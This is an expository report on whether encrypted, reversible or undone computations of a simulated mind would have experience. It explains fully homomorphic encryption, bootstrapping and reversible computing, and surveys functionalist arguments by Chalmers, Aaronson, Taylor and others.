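# Whether encrypted, reversible and undone computations host experience

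## How a program can run encrypted, run reversibly, or be undone

Computational functionalism, one of the main positions in the philosophy of mind, is the view that running the right computation is enough for experience. Experience means what it is like to taste coffee or feel a pinch, not the behaviour that goes with it. If functionalists are right, a brain has experiences because of the program its neurons run, and a computer running the same program would have them too.

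Suppose a computer can run a mind, though many philosophers deny this. It could then run the mind encrypted, going through every step of the program while the numbers in its memory looked like random noise to anyone without the key. It could run the mind reversibly, never erasing any information, so that it could go back from any step to the one before. It could also run the mind forward for an hour and then exactly undo that hour, returning the memory to its starting state with no record that anything had happened.

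Does the mind have experiences in these cases? If so, does it have less experience than in an ordinary run, the same amount, or, when the hour runs once forward and once back, twice as much? Functionalism alone doesn't answer these questions. It ties experience to implementation, the relation a physical system has to a program it really runs, and two functionalists can disagree about whether a scrambled or self-cancelling process really runs the program.

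This report first explains how these computations work, because intuitions about them often rest on a rough picture. For example, an encrypted computer usually has a copy of its own key, in encrypted form, and uses it constantly, though it is natural to imagine that it has none.

### Arithmetic on encrypted bits

With ordinary encryption, someone has to decrypt the data before a computer can do anything useful with it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on the data without decrypting it, and the result is also encrypted, so only the key holder can read it. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that this might be possible, because they had noticed that multiplying two numbers encrypted with RSA, then a new cipher, gives the encrypted form of their product. The cryptographer Craig Gentry proposed the first plausibly secure scheme for unlimited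 computation in 2009, according to an overview in the computing magazine ACM Queue.

Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains the idea with a simpler scheme that needs nothing beyond whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a single bit m (a 0 or a 1), pick a large random number q and a small random number r, and compute

c = pq + 2r + m.

Here m is the plaintext and c is the ciphertext. To decrypt, compute

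m = (c mod p) mod 2,

where c mod p means the distance from c to the nearest multiple of p, counted as negative if c lies below that multiple. The term pq drops out and leaves 2r + m. Since 2r is even, the remainder is odd exactly when m is 1.

Suppose p = 101. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 6 + 1 = 714. With q = 5 and r = 2, the bit 0 becomes 505 + 4 + 0 = 509. Someone who doesn't know p can still add and multiply 714 and 509.

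Adding the ciphertexts gives 1,223. The key holder subtracts the nearest multiple of 101, which is 1,212, and gets 11. Because 11 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1. This is the correct XOR of the two hidden bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying the ciphertexts gives 363,426, which is 28 above the nearest multiple of 101. Because 28 is even, the product decrypts to 0. This is the correct AND of the hidden bits, which is 1 only when both are 1.

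This works with other numbers too, because the sum of two ciphertexts is a multiple of p plus the sum of their remainders, and their product is a multiple of p plus the product of their remainders. Odd and even numbers add the way 1 and 0 combine under XOR, and multiply the way 1 and 0 combine under AND.

XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any logic circuit, and hence any program that runs for a fixed number of steps. (Adding 1 to a ciphertext flips the bit inside it, which supplies NOT.) One such circuit could compute the state of a simulated brain a millisecond from now from its present state. If every XOR is replaced with an addition and every AND with a multiplication, the circuit can take an encrypted brain state and output the next one, still encrypted, which can be used directly as the next input.

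The security depends on the small random term 2r. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone who collected two or three of them could find p with Euclid's method for greatest common divisors, which is fast even on enormous numbers. The extra term leaves an attacker with only near-multiples of p, and the known ways of finding p from those take time that grows roughly exponentially as the numbers get longer.

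Anyone could find a key of 101 immediately by trial and error. In Gentry's sample settings, p is λ² bits long and q is λ⁵ bits long, where λ is a security parameter. If λ is 128, a common level of security, the ciphertext for a single bit takes up about four gigabytes. Practical schemes use a different kind of arithmetic.

### Noise, and how bootstrapping resets it

Cryptographers call the remainder 2r + m the noise of a ciphertext. In the example, 714 has noise 7 and 509 has noise 4. Their sum has noise 7 + 4 = 11, and their product has noise 7 × 4 = 28. Decryption works as long as the noise stays below p/2, here 50.5, because above that the nearest multiple of p is the wrong one.

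Two multiplications are enough to exceed the limit. Multiplying 714 by itself gives a noise of 49, just inside the limit, and the result correctly decrypts to 1. Multiplying by 714 again should give a noise of 343. But the key holder can only measure the distance to the nearest multiple of 101, and 343 is 40 more than three times 101, so the key holder finds 40. That is even and decrypts to 0, although 1 AND 1 AND 1 is 1. A larger key postpones the failure, but the number of digits in the new noise is roughly the sum of the numbers of digits in the two noises multiplied. Any key of fixed size therefore fails after a long enough chain of multiplications, and a simulated brain would need a very long chain.

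Decryption removes noise because it returns the bare bit, which the key holder can encrypt again. But the machine doing the computing is not supposed to see the bare bit. Gentry's solution, which he named bootstrapping, is to decrypt the ciphertext while everything is still encrypted. This is possible because a homomorphic scheme can run programs on encrypted inputs, and decryption is itself a program that takes a key and a ciphertext and returns a bit. The key holder encrypts the secret key, bit by bit, and gives the machine the encrypted copy. When a ciphertext gets too noisy, the machine runs the decryption program on it, using the encrypted key as the other input. Because the program runs on encrypted inputs, it returns an encryption of the plaintext bit instead of the bit itself.

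Running the decryption program removes the old noise but adds some new noise. If the new noise is low enough to allow at least one more addition or multiplication, the machine can alternate between computing and refreshing indefinitely.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller who doesn't trust the staff and has them assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the jeweller locks the key to the first box inside a second one. When the first box's gloves stiffen, the worker pushes that box through a slot into the second, unlocks it there, and continues with the second box's gloves, without ever touching a ring with bare hands.

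The integer scheme above can't quite do this as it stands, because its decryption step involves dividing by p, and that long calculation generates too much noise. The solution is to publish a hint, which is a long list of numbers in which some small, secret subset adds up to 1/p. Decryption then requires only a short sum, which the scheme can handle. This adds a further assumption, that nobody can find the subset.

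The evaluation key is the data a machine needs to compute on ciphertexts. It is public and doesn't let the machine read anything, but in a scheme with bootstrapping it includes the secret key in encrypted form. The scheme can use a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, or a single key encrypted under itself. The second option needs fewer keys, but it assumes that publishing a self-encrypted key is safe. That seems to be true of the usual schemes, though it is hard to prove. Either way, a machine running an encrypted mind would repeatedly decrypt the mind's states inside another layer of encryption, and no readable state or key would ever appear in its memory.

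### The key holder doesn't do the computing

A machine could trivially "compute on encrypted data" by attaching the program's name to the ciphertexts and sending everything back. The key holder would then decrypt the inputs, run the program, and get the right answer. If homomorphic encryption amounted to this, encrypted minds would pose no puzzle, since the mind's computation would take place at decryption.

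Cryptographers rule out leaving the computation to the decryption step by requiring compactness. A ciphertext that comes out of a computation must be as small as a fresh one and take the same amount of work to decrypt, however long the computation was. Suppose a machine computes a year of someone's life under encryption. Decrypting the final brain state then takes the key holder no more work than decrypting the first. (Decrypting a thousand intermediate states takes a thousand times as much work as decrypting one, but only because there are more states to read.) So whatever turned the first state into the last happened on the machine, before anyone used the key.

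### What an onlooker can and cannot see

Modern schemes follow the same plan but use polynomials instead of whole numbers. *How To Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) describes a version in which the secret key is a polynomial s with small coefficients and up to 65,536 terms. A ciphertext for a number m is a pair of polynomials. The first, C₁, is random, and the second is C₂ = s·C₁ + 1,000,000·m + a small error, rounded to whole numbers. The key holder computes C₂ − s·C₁, which is roughly 1,000,000·m, and divides by 1,000,000 to get approximately m. All coefficients wrap around at a limit, initially 10³⁰⁰, so they can't grow without bound as the integers did. Each multiplication lowers the limit by a factor of a million, so the machine can do about 50 multiplications in a row before it has to bootstrap.

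The claim that nobody without the key can tell the ciphertexts from random noise depends on the Ring Learning With Errors assumption, a conjecture that no feasible procedure can distinguish pairs like (C₁, C₂) from two polynomials picked at random.

The word "feasible" matters because the ciphertexts and public keys together generally do determine the plaintext. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible secret key until one fitted. The mind's states are therefore still in the machine, in the sense that its physical state determines them, but nobody can work them out in any realistic amount of time.

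Encryption hides the data but not, by itself, the program. An operator watching the machine sees a sequence of additions, multiplications and refreshes applied to numbers that look random. If the operator knows that the circuit is a brain simulator, encryption doesn't conceal this. To hide the program as well, the key holder can encrypt a description of it and have the machine run a general-purpose circuit that executes whatever description it receives. Gentry mentions this option for a user who wants to search files without revealing the search terms.

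The sequence of operations also can't depend on the data. A normal program can skip work it doesn't need, for instance by reading only the relevant half of a list, but an encrypted program has to read every input every time, because skipping half the list would reveal that it was irrelevant. A machine running an encrypted mind would therefore perform the same operations in the same order whether the mind was asleep or in a panic, and only the numbers it operated on would differ.

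### What it costs today

According to ACM Queue, the earliest implementations needed about half an hour for a single logic gate. The best current measurements come from running language models on encrypted text. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system presented at a computer-systems conference in September 2026, ran Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments). On one Nvidia B200 chip, it took 241 seconds to produce the first token of the answer. The unencrypted model takes 0.02 seconds on the same chip, so encryption made it about 12,000 times slower. Using eight chips reduced the encrypted time to 43 seconds. The system bootstrapped 5,890 times along the way.

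Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, report 366 seconds for the same model and prompt length on an older Nvidia H100, where Jayashankar and colleagues measured 370. In Fan and Chen's set-up, as the thought experiments assume, the user keeps the secret key and the server gets only the ciphertexts and the evaluation keys.

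At a chip conference in 2026, Intel demonstrated Heracles, a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Tom's Hardware, in *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, reports that it runs 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel server processor. Both chips were computing on encrypted data, so this figure can't be compared with the factor of 12,000.

With that slowdown, a mind that runs in real time unencrypted would take more than three hours to run each second of its life when encrypted, which is an engineering problem.

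These systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that can only add, multiply and shift numbers around. Every other function in the model must be replaced by a polynomial approximation. The encrypted Llama is therefore very close to the original program but not identical gate for gate, a small difference that could matter to a strict functionalist. Schemes that work on single bits, like the toy scheme above, avoid this discrepancy, so a thought experiment can stipulate one of those.

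### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing grew out of a question about the least energy a computation must turn into heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that the unavoidable heat comes from erasing information.

When a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 is reset to 0, two possible pasts lead to the same present. The microscopic laws of physics don't allow this for a system as a whole, because distinct states always evolve into distinct states. The difference between the two pasts must therefore pass into the surroundings, as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Present-day computers dissipate far more than this in other ways. The limit applies to erasing, not to computing as such, which suggests that a computer that never erased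 anything could in principle use arbitrarily little energy.

Ordinary logic gates do erase. If an AND gate puts out 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, or 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output alone doesn't tell which. The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, does the same job without losing anything. It has three bits going in and three coming out. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1:

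(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b)).

If c starts as 0, it ends up as a AND b. Applying the gate a second time restores c to its original value, so the gate is its own inverse.

Toffoli gates can implement any program, but each gate tends to leave behind intermediate data, which fills the memory in a long program. Erasing this data would produce the heat that the gates were meant to avoid. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, published a solution in 1973. The program computes the answer, copies it to a separate part of memory, and then uncomputes, which means running the steps of the computation in reverse order so that the working memory returns exactly to its starting state. For a single AND gate with both inputs equal to 1, the routine looks like this.

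| Step | a | b | Work bit | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: Toffoli gate on a, b and the work bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy: flip the output bit if the work bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute: the same Toffoli gate again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For one gate, this is a roundabout way to compute an AND. In a long program, the work bits would hold all the intermediate results, and the last stage would retrace the whole computation. This takes about twice as many steps, plus enough memory to store those results.

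Without the copying step, the machine computes, uncomputes, and stops with its memory exactly as it was before the run. If the program was a mind, the memory holds no record of what the mind concluded, or that it concluded anything.

Whether a trace survives outside the computer's memory depends on the hardware. A laptop can run a program made entirely of Toffoli gates forward and then backward, returning its memory to its starting state. But its circuits give off heat at each step, and that heat carries some information about the intermediate states into the room. The computation can leave no record anywhere only if the machine's physics is reversible as well as the program.

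Physicists have described two main kinds of machine that would come close to running reversibly. In a ballistic computer, something like a set of frictionless billiard balls coasts through the computation. In a Brownian computer, random thermal jostling pushes the machine from one step to the next and often back again, with a slight bias forward. The enzyme that copies genes into RNA works somewhat like this.

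Bennett's routine suits a task that takes an input, computes and returns an output, so it is harder to apply to a mind. Hanson (1992), in *Reversible Agents*, pointed out that an agent doesn't fit this format, since it keeps observing its surroundings, acting on them and talking to others, and asked whether such an agent must produce extra entropy. Undoing has a similar difficulty, because rewinding the computer won't remove what the mind has said from a listener's memory. The thought experiment is therefore cleanest with a mind cut off from the outside world, perhaps dreaming or living in a simulated environment that the machine rewinds along with it.

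### The quantum version

Between measurements, a quantum computer has to work reversibly. Its state changes only by unitary transformations, and every unitary transformation U has an inverse U⁻¹. Applying U and then U⁻¹ returns the computer to its original state (U⁻¹U is the identity).

Programmers of quantum computers have a practical reason to undo a computation. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this as a routine step for getting rid of garbage. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of many inputs x at once, and quantum algorithms get their speed by making the branches of the superposition interfere so that wrong answers cancel. If a subroutine leaves scratch work g(x) in memory, different branches carry different leftovers, which stops them from interfering. So the programmer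 copies out whatever the algorithm needs and then applies U⁻¹, the inverse of the subroutine, to clear the rest.

In this setting, the undoing fails if anything outside the machine has picked up a record that distinguishes the branches. Two qubits (quantum bits) are enough to show it. Put the first in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and set the second to 0. A gate that flips the second when the first is 1 produces the state

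(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

in which the two qubits always agree. Apply the gate again and the original state comes back. But suppose that a stray photon has interacted with the second qubit in between and now carries its value. The three together are in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and undoing the gate gives

(|000⟩ + |101⟩)/√2.

The second qubit has returned to 0 as planned, but the first has not returned to its superposition because it is now entangled with the photon. Nothing the programmer does to the two qubits alone will remove that entanglement.

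Physicists call this spread of information into the surroundings decoherence. If only one photon carried the information, someone could in theory catch it and reverse the interaction, but real surroundings contain so many particles that the process can't be reversed in practice. A quantum computer running a mind in superposition can therefore get its starting state back only if no camera, air molecule or photon carries information about which branch the mind was in, whereas a classical computer can restore its working memory even if a camera has filmed the screen.

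### Where the puzzles came from

In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, posted in May 2001 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in how technology might transform human life, Lee Corbin (2001) argued that a conscious reversible machine would also be conscious when it ran in reverse. Corbin started from the view, shared by every functionalist Corbin knew, that a computer would be conscious if it executed the right program. Bennett had already shown that any computation can run reversibly.

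The cryptographer Hal Finney had suggested that the question might have no meaning. In his reply to Corbin, *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, Finney (2001) called the puzzle an excellent thought experiment and made it harder. He asked what happens in a Brownian computer that goes back and forth over each thought many times while the mind remembers thinking it once. He was still defending the puzzle on the list five days later.

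The thought experiment of the encrypted mind came after Gentry's discovery, and Aaronson credits it to his former student Andy Drucker. A homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain runs while the only copy of the key is hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, it looks like a machine processing meaningless data. Aaronson asked whether it would still produce your consciousness. In the same talk, he asked whether a brain simulated by U would have the same thoughts a second time when U⁻¹ ran, and floated the proposal that a system must produce irreversible decoherence to be conscious. A note at the top of the published version describes the talk as entertainment that nobody should take seriously, and challenges anyone who does to come up with an account that handles all of the paradoxes.

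In 2017 Jason Resch asked more specific questions about the encrypted mind. Does decrypting the state after every step change what the simulated person feels, compared with decrypting only at the end? What if someone deletes the key before the computation begins? Would you let a doctor upload you in encrypted form, to guarantee your privacy, if it might turn you into a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing?

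In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, who writes online as jessicata, argues step by step that conscious encrypted minds are probably possible and that, if so, the mind in some sense exceeds physics. Taylor presents two things as new: the argument that encrypted computers are conscious if ordinary digital ones are, and the metaphysical conclusions. The thought experiment itself came from Drucker by way of Aaronson's talk.

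## The view that the same computation gives the same experience

The most direct functionalist answer is that an encrypted mind has all the experience of an unencrypted one, because it runs the same program. But someone watching the machine would say that it was adding and multiplying enormous, meaningless numbers. A functionalist needs a definition of implementation to say that it is also simulating a brain.

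### What it takes to run a program

In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers worked out a detailed definition of when a physical system implements a computation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), he holds that a system does so when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He describes a computation as a set of components, such as the bits in a memory, with a rule that determines each component's next value from the current values and any inputs.

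To implement the computation, a machine must have a separate physical region for each component, with a mapping from that region's states to the component's values. Several physical states can map to the same value, so any voltage within a range can count as a 1. Whenever the machine is in a state that maps to a given formal state, it must reliably move to a state that maps to the next formal state under the rule. This must hold for every case the rule covers, including those that never come up on a particular run.

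In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains why the unused cases matter. A videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but it couldn't have gone through any other, so he doesn't count it as a cognitive system. The conditions are very hard to meet by accident when they include the unused cases. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each state adds a condition on what the machine would do next.

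Bishop argues against this requirement in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, and Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's worry that cutting a connection the machine isn't using would break one of the what-if conditions, though it's hard to believe that the cut would end an experience. A defender of encrypted minds doesn't have to settle this dispute if the encrypted run meets the strict version of the requirement.

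### Checking the toy scheme

In Gentry's whole-number scheme, the decryption formula can serve as the mapping, since it takes each ciphertext to a bit. Each bit of the simulated brain has its own ciphertext in its own stretch of memory, and each gate has its own addition or multiplication. As long as the noise stays within its limit, addition matches XOR and multiplication matches AND under this mapping.

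The machine would also have handled a bit that it never received. In the earlier example, with a key of 101, it held 714 for a 1 and 509 for a 0. If the second bit had been a 1, with the same random numbers, it would have held 510 instead of 509. The same addition would have given 1,224, which is 12 above a multiple of 101 and decrypts to 0, the XOR of 1 and 1. The same multiplication would have given 364,140, which is 35 above a multiple of 101 and decrypts to 1, the AND of 1 and 1.

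Bootstrapping changes the ciphertext but not the bit it encrypts, so under the mapping, the simulated brain's state doesn't change during this step. Ciphertexts with too much noise wouldn't fit the mapping, but Chalmers lets the mapping leave out states that the machine can't reach, and bootstrapping keeps the machine from reaching those states.

One might object that the mapping groups the machine's states unnaturally. It counts both 714 and 510 as 1 but 509 as 0, and nobody without the key would sort them that way. Chalmers discusses a similar objection about rocks but doesn't rely on it, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural groupings that would support it. He does suggest that a better definition might require one uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition. The toy scheme would probably meet that requirement, since it uses the same multiplication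 procedure for every AND, whatever the numbers.

The mapping is also far from arbitrary, because a wrong key, such as 89 instead of 101, gives a reading that soon breaks the rules.

| Number in memory | Read with the key 101 | Read with the wrong key 89 |
|---|---|---|
| 714 | 1 | 0 |
| 509 | 0 | 1 |
| 714 × 509 = 363,426 | 0, which is correct for 1 AND 0 | 1, which is wrong for 0 AND 1 |

The remainders start out small with the right key, which leaves room to multiply them before they overflow. A wrong key gives remainders anywhere in the range, so most products overflow and the values read with that key no longer follow the program.

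Practical schemes fit the definition less neatly. CKKS usually packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and spreads each number across all of it, so the numbers don't have separate regions. Chalmers noticed a milder version of this problem in ordinary computers, which move data around in memory as space becomes free. He suggested that the hardware implements one program in the strict sense, and that a purely mathematical relation connects that program to the one we care about. Decryption is a mathematical relation, so it could provide this connection. But Chalmers left open how far the conditions can be loosened before the wrong systems meet them, and a critic of encrypted minds could argue that decryption loosens them too far.

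### From the same program to the same experience

One reason to think that an encrypted machine running the program would also have the experience is Chalmers's argument that a system's causal organization fixes its experiences. He supports this with a thought experiment he calls dancing qualia. Suppose that a brain and a silicon copy with the same organization had different experiences, so that one saw red where the other saw blue. Replacing the brain's neurons a few at a time would turn it into the copy. Somewhere along the way, there must be two stages that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but still differ in experience.

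Chalmers imagines installing both versions of that tenth of the brain in one head, with a switch between them. If the two systems had different experiences, flipping the switch would change what the person sees from red to blue and back. The person would never notice, because their thoughts and reports would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the two systems have the same experience.

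The argument works just as well with encryption in place of silicon. A tenth of an ordinary brain simulation could run encrypted, with converters at the border that encrypt incoming signals and decrypt outgoing ones. The other nine tenths would get exactly the same signals as without encryption. They would have to wait longer for them, but a simulation can pause. Switching between the plain and the encrypted tenth would again make no difference that the person could notice. The encrypted part could then grow until it included the whole brain and its simulated surroundings. At that point no signals would cross the border, and the machine would no longer need the converters or the key.

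This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that a person's experiences can change without the person being able to notice. But the same objection applies to silicon brains, so it gives a functionalist no reason to treat encryption differently.

### Taylor's steps

In October 2025, Taylor, writing as jessicata, published an argument about encrypted minds that doesn't rely on a definition of implementation. It starts with an ordinary computer and changes one thing at a time, so anyone who disagrees has to say which change removes the experience. The argument introduces encryption between steps 5 and 9. Taylor is mainly interested in beliefs, such as your belief that there is a wall behind you. The argument assumes supervenience, meaning that each possible physical state of the universe comes with exactly one mental state.

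Step 5 is that a digital computer can be conscious if it runs a suitable program, such as a brain emulation. Taylor argues that if no computer could reproduce a mind's behaviour, physics would have to allow hypercomputation, which no ordinary computer could do in any amount of time. If a computer could reproduce the behaviour but not the experience, then gradually replacing a brain with a simulation would make the experience fade or suddenly vanish while the person behaved as usual. Taylor adds that knowing computers can't be conscious would mean knowing we aren't living in a computer simulation, and that this seems presumptuous. This last reason is the weakest, since someone with independent grounds for a biological theory can accept that consequence.

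People who reject step 5 have to hold that brains do something no computer can do, or that experience depends on the material. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two forms of this position, which philosophers call biological naturalism. In one, something about living brains gives them abilities that standard computers will never have in practice. In the other, a computer might seem conscious from the outside but lack the fine-grained processes that consciousness requires. On either view, encrypting a program doesn't change whether it has experience, because the unencrypted program had none.

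Step 6 is the conjecture that homomorphic encryption can withstand any physically possible computer, including a quantum computer. People who reject it must think that physically possible computers could break every such scheme in a reasonable time. But even if someone found a fast way to break the encryption, the machine would still do the same additions and multiplications, so the next three steps would be largely unaffected. Taylor needs the conjecture for a later conclusion, that an encrypted mind would know things that nobody could efficiently work out from physics.

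In step 7, someone encrypts the conscious program and leaves the key next to the machine. Taylor compares the encryption to a virtual machine, a program that imitates one computer inside another. Anyone who accepts conscious computers has to tolerate some virtualization, and there is no obvious reason to exclude this kind.

Taylor also appeals to the intuition that you "can't get something from nothing". A company might employ brain emulations and encrypt them, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. After decryption, the company would get the same work as before, which might include papers about consciousness. Encryption only adds a layer of arithmetic and doesn't remove any part of the brain responsible for experience, so Taylor doubts that it could get rid of the experience.

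A recorded lecture complicates this intuition, because it also delivers the results of conscious thought, with no thinking during playback. The thinking behind the lecture took place earlier, whereas nobody had written the encrypted worker's paper before the machine ran. A harder case is Ned Block's imaginary lookup table, which produces intelligent conversation by finding each reply in a gigantic list. If the table has no mind, intelligent output can't prove experience. But the case for the encrypted worker's experience doesn't rest on output alone, because the machine also goes through every intermediate state of the brain, and the key holder could decrypt any of them.

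Taylor calls someone who rejects step 7 a "picky quasi-functionalist", meaning a person who accepts minds in silicon but not in ciphertext, even when the key is available. *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, a blog post that appeared on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, adds that this position makes philosophical zombies possible, because the encrypted mind would still believe that it was conscious. The picky functionalist also has to name something that a virtual machine preserves and encryption destroys. Readability is the obvious candidate, but anyone can read the mind's states while the key is available. So a functionalist who cares about readability will probably accept step 7 and start objecting when the key is taken away.

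In step 8 the key moves further away, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year off, which takes about 10¹⁸ moves. People who think distance matters can say that the experience stops at some particular centimetre and would return if someone moved the key back by a centimetre. Or they can say that it fades gradually, although the mind behaves exactly the same throughout. Taylor also asks what happens if the machine finishes the run while the key is far away and someone then brings the key back. The decrypted results would be those of a conscious mind, and again they would have come from nothing.

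Arguments from tiny steps can mislead, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald but losing all of them does. Moving the key is different because every hair is part of the head of hair, whereas the key takes no part in the run at any distance. The machine uses only the encrypted copy of the key inside its evaluation key, and that copy stays where it is. Chalmers lists moving a system in space among the changes that preserve its causal organization, and in this case the system itself doesn't move.

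In step 9 someone destroys the distant key. Taylor asks whether your consciousness could depend directly on something a light-year away that you couldn't observe. If your behaviour also depended on the key, the effect would have to travel faster than light. If it didn't, your experience could disappear without changing anything you said or did, which raises the problem with zombies again. It's also unclear whether the experience would return if someone later guessed the key.

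Relativity makes rejecting step 9 harder still to defend. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which moment on the machine coincides with the destruction of a key a light-year away, and their answers can span almost two years, so there is no objective moment when the experience stops. Anyone who rejects step 9 must therefore accept that consciousness depends on the state of the whole universe in a way that local facts about the machine don't determine.

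A commenter on Taylor's post tested the locality assumption by imagining two distant quantum computers, Alice and Bob. Each alone produces only random noise, but anyone who brings them together can read off a joint computation, which might be a mind. Whether Alice has been running a mind then seems to depend on what happened to Bob. The commenter wasn't sure that anyone could build such a pair, and Taylor replied that non-locality would be essential to that computation. The reply seems right, and it doesn't undermine step 9, because a key in a drawer does no computing, unlike Bob, which does half of it.

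Taylor concludes that an encrypted mind with no key anywhere is probably conscious. Step 8 looks secure if one accepts step 7, because the key does so little. The moves most open to dispute are from brains to computers and from ordinary virtualization to encryption.

### Which stage would host the experience

An encrypted run consists of encrypting, computing and decrypting. Encrypting only disguises a state that already exists, so the experience is unlikely to happen there. The remaining candidates are the computing, the decrypting, or the two together.

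Celene argues that if there is any experience, it must belong to the encrypted computation, since decrypting text probably doesn't produce consciousness. Celene also considers the view that neither the computation nor the decryption is enough alone, and the mind is conscious only when someone decrypts it. That would be strange, because the key holder could wait a hundred years before decrypting. Defenders of this view would also need to explain why the decryptions that the machine runs inside the encryption, during bootstrapping, don't count.

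In the discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected that decryption can perform any share of the computation. Someone can always devise a "decryption" that turns an arbitrary string into a chosen computation. Between that extreme and no encryption, schemes can shift progressively more of the real computing into decryption. For example, a machine could run a low-resolution version of the mind, and decryption could add the missing detail.

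The other side pointed out that a person could find the key by guessing, if there was a way to check each guess. Each check needs little memory and doesn't depend on the others, so nothing in the search resembles a train of thought. This is a good reason not to place the experience in the search, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about how much work remains once someone has the key.

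Compactness, the rule that decrypting must take no more work after a long computation than after a short one, does answer it. Celene's post quotes a definition by Autumn Russell, who posed a version of the encrypted-mind puzzle. In Russell's notation, for any program f,

DECODE(key, EMBED(f)(ENCODE(key, data))) = f(data).

DECODE takes the key and a ciphertext as inputs, but not f. Compactness prevents EMBED(f) from passing along a copy of f for DECODE to run, which the restriction on inputs alone would not prevent.

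If the simulated brain updates once a millisecond, a year of its life takes about 30 billion updates. Even if decrypting the final brain state took as much work as one update, it would be only about one part in 30 billion of the total work. The low-resolution scheme fails for the same reason. To recover any missing detail that depended on the events of the year, the key holder would have to run the year again at full resolution, and the work would grow with the length of the run.

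The contrived schemes do exist, as the commenter says, and the last stage of some of them might well host an experience, but they aren't fully homomorphic encryption in the cryptographers' sense. In a compact scheme, decryption can add only what someone could work out from the final ciphertext with little computation, so an experience that lasts a year has to take place on the machine.

### What the encrypted mind would notice

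Russell asked what an encrypted mind could be experiencing, given that all its inputs and outputs look like random noise, and whether it would feel like having a seizure all the time.

In a thought experiment by Chalmers, little demons replace the neurons in a brain and do the same work. Neighbouring demons then merge until a single demon runs the whole system by updating marks on paper. The demon sees only the marks. If there are experiences of colour and sound, they belong to the system that the demon maintains. Likewise, someone inspecting the machine's memory during an encrypted run would find noise, but the simulated person's inputs are the hidden bits. If those bits describe a quiet room, the person would see a quiet room.

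Resch raised a related difficulty in 2017. If the encrypted mind is conscious, how can it access its own mental states without the key? If it isn't conscious, it is a zombie, at least until someone decrypts it. A member of the mailing list replied that people can't decrypt their own brains either. We aren't aware of our neurons firing, and if we were, we couldn't match the firings to our thoughts. You remember your breakfast because one part of your brain affects another, and you don't need to know how your brain encodes the memory. The member argued that the encrypted brain can remember too, because its ciphertexts affect each other in the same way as the brain states they encrypt.

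If this is right, it makes no difference to the simulated person whether the computation is decrypted after every step, only at the end, or never, which answers Resch's questions about when to decrypt. Decryption only makes a readable copy of a state the machine already has.

Another list member wrote that deleting the key doesn't change the person's experience either, but makes them less likely to be able to communicate with anyone outside. The member would still refuse to let a doctor upload them in encrypted form, because they feared failing to arrive where they meant to go, not dying in the process. They would also refuse ordinary teleportation if they heard that the operators had lost the key to the box at the other end.

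## The view that experience requires irreversible physical change

In his 2014 talk, Aaronson proposed that a conscious system must "participate fully in the Arrow of Time", the one-way direction in which eggs break and never unbreak. He agreed that it also needs a suitable organization and has to carry out complex computations. On his proposal, it might matter a great deal whether a machine gives off heat or whether someone could rewind it. Functionalists who accept encrypted minds think these physical facts make no difference as long as the machine runs the right program.

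On this view, a system has experience only if it continually amplifies microscopic fluctuations, such as random changes in a nerve cell's ion channels, into large, stable records. The amplification must produce irreversible decoherence, and it must be part of how the system works rather than a by-product.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) had already developed the idea over 85 pages, focusing mainly on its consequences for free will. In the talk, Aaronson offered it as a position that deserved more attention than it got, not as one he knew to be correct. He sees no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer. He also doesn't think that consciousness causes decoherence, which happens all the time in stars and asteroids without any observer. He proposes only that experience requires irreversible decoherence, which also occurs in things that presumably feel nothing,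 such as stars.

### Why giving off heat isn't enough

One of Aaronson's readers asked whether the condition excluded anything, since even moving a stapler leaves physical traces that nobody can completely remove. An ordinary laptop also gives off heat that nobody will ever gather up to reverse the physical changes it made. If irreversible decoherence were the only extra requirement, a laptop simulating a brain would meet it, whether the simulation was unencrypted, encrypted, or run forward and then backward.

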